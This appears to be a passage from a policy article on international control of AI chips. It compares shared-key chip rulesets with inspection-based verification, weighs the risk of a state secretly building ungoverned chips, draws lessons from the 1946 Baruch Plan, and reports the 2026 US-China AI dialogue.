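The other states would take longest to free their chips if the state that cheated were an approver, because it could refuse to sign the update needed to do so. The United States and China would probably demand vetoes before joining, and those vetoes would therefore make a ruleset more dangerous to each of them if the other cheated. The treaty could let the other four holders suspend the rules without an approver's signature, but they could then also remove a safeguard that an honest approver wanted to keep.

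A verification agreement can collapse suddenly, because every member owns chips that could start forbidden work within hours. In the model, the danger of the resulting race makes the agreement more stable, because it gives members more reason to cooperate. But they would still face that race if the agreement collapsed anyway, perhaps because of a false alarm. A ruleset would be better than a verification agreement if a few hours of rule-breaking could give one state a decisive advantage, because verification would detect the violation too late. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie didn't find it plausible that a few hours would be enough.

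Small violations need not end either kind of agreement. A state caught with a secret data centre could accept more intrusive inspections for a time, although the other states would wonder how many more secret data centres it had.

### Making chips without the mechanism

A state that left a ruleset agreement by making ungoverned chips would do so gradually, and Aarne and Petrie expect the other members to have time to react. They also note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that members could deliberately keep the supply chain divided.

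Gradual exit can still be dangerous, because a state doesn't need as many new chips as it has governed ones. Suppose a factory makes 20,000 ungoverned chips a month, each half as fast as NVIDIA's H100. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, a year's production could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 24 days, so a state that hid this production for a year could then exceed a cap of that size within a month. Inspectors would therefore have to watch factories in China as closely as those in Taiwan, and members would need to track the chips they owned before the agreement.

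How soon China could leave this way is uncertain. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to "build out their own chip stack", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was "probably many years behind" but gave no figures. His government had just tightened its chip restrictions, so he had a reason to say these were working. The few orders are weak evidence about the quality of Chinese chips, because Beijing had been discouraging purchases of American chips since the H20 dispute.

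Even if Bessent is right about individual chips, a state can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them. In 2025 Huawei introduced a system that joins 384 of its Ascend AI chips and uses far more electricity than NVIDIA's nearest equivalent. Leaving an agreement this way would probably be expensive for China, but not impossible.

If an agreement gives China access to better chips than it can make, China will need the agreement less as its own chips improve. The United States may therefore get better terms now than later, but it also has the least reason to share control while its lead is large.

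### The Baruch Plan

The United States was in a similar position in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the control system was working.

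Baruch also insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment for breaking the agreement. The earlier American report that supplied most of the plan had not asked for this. Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee behind that report, thought the demand unnecessary because no Security Council vote could make a great power accept punishment, and if one seized the authority's plants, the others would have warning and could respond.

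Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls separately. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while America still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required America to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own.

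On 30 December the Commission voted ten to none to approve a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report achieved nothing without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The dispute over vetoes and timing was enough to prevent an agreement, but settling it might not have produced one, because Stalin was already determined to have a bomb and might have rejected any plan.

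A negotiation over chip keys could fail in the same way. The United States might refuse to share its signing power until inspectors had examined China's data centres and factories, while China might refuse to admit inspectors until it had a key. But chips are easier to place under joint control in stages than bombs were. Each country could start with 10,000 governed chips that accept only jointly signed firmware, let the other inspect them, and then convert a larger batch. If one country stopped, the other would have lost little.

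Governed chips would also avoid part of the dispute over the veto. A chip that enforces a cap can block a forbidden training run without a vote, whereas Baruch needed a way to punish violations after they happened. The dispute would return whenever key holders wanted to disable a cheating state's chips or that state refused to sign a repair.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States have started talking about AI, but on much narrower subjects. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that they held their first AI dialogue within trade talks in the United States. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it in September.

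After a summit later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes President Trump as wanting to leave the technology "exactly where it is". President Xi Jinping said it must stay under human control.

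Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for passing those reports to each other.

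Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation unless a human is involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to UDN, but there seems to be no public account yet of whether it took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, was still proposing that the round cover what developers must do before they release a system.

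The dialogue has produced a plan for alerts and a broad statement about military AI. These could build some trust, and a working alert channel would give both governments practice sharing sensitive information. But McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

Talks between the United States and China have largely left out control of chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the trade and investment boards created after the May summit leave advanced semiconductors and export controls "outside the room". Disputes over both were still open in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China might also object to a two-country arrangement, at least in public. Xinhua's *China is willing to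 maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

No announcement from the dialogue has endorsed shared control of chip keys or any common rule for what chips may compute. Britain has supported the idea by commissioning Aarne and Petrie's report through its research agency, ARIA, but that doesn't commit the government to accepting shared keys. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would at first rely on inspectors rather than shared keys, and they acknowledge that the political will for even that agreement does not yet exist.
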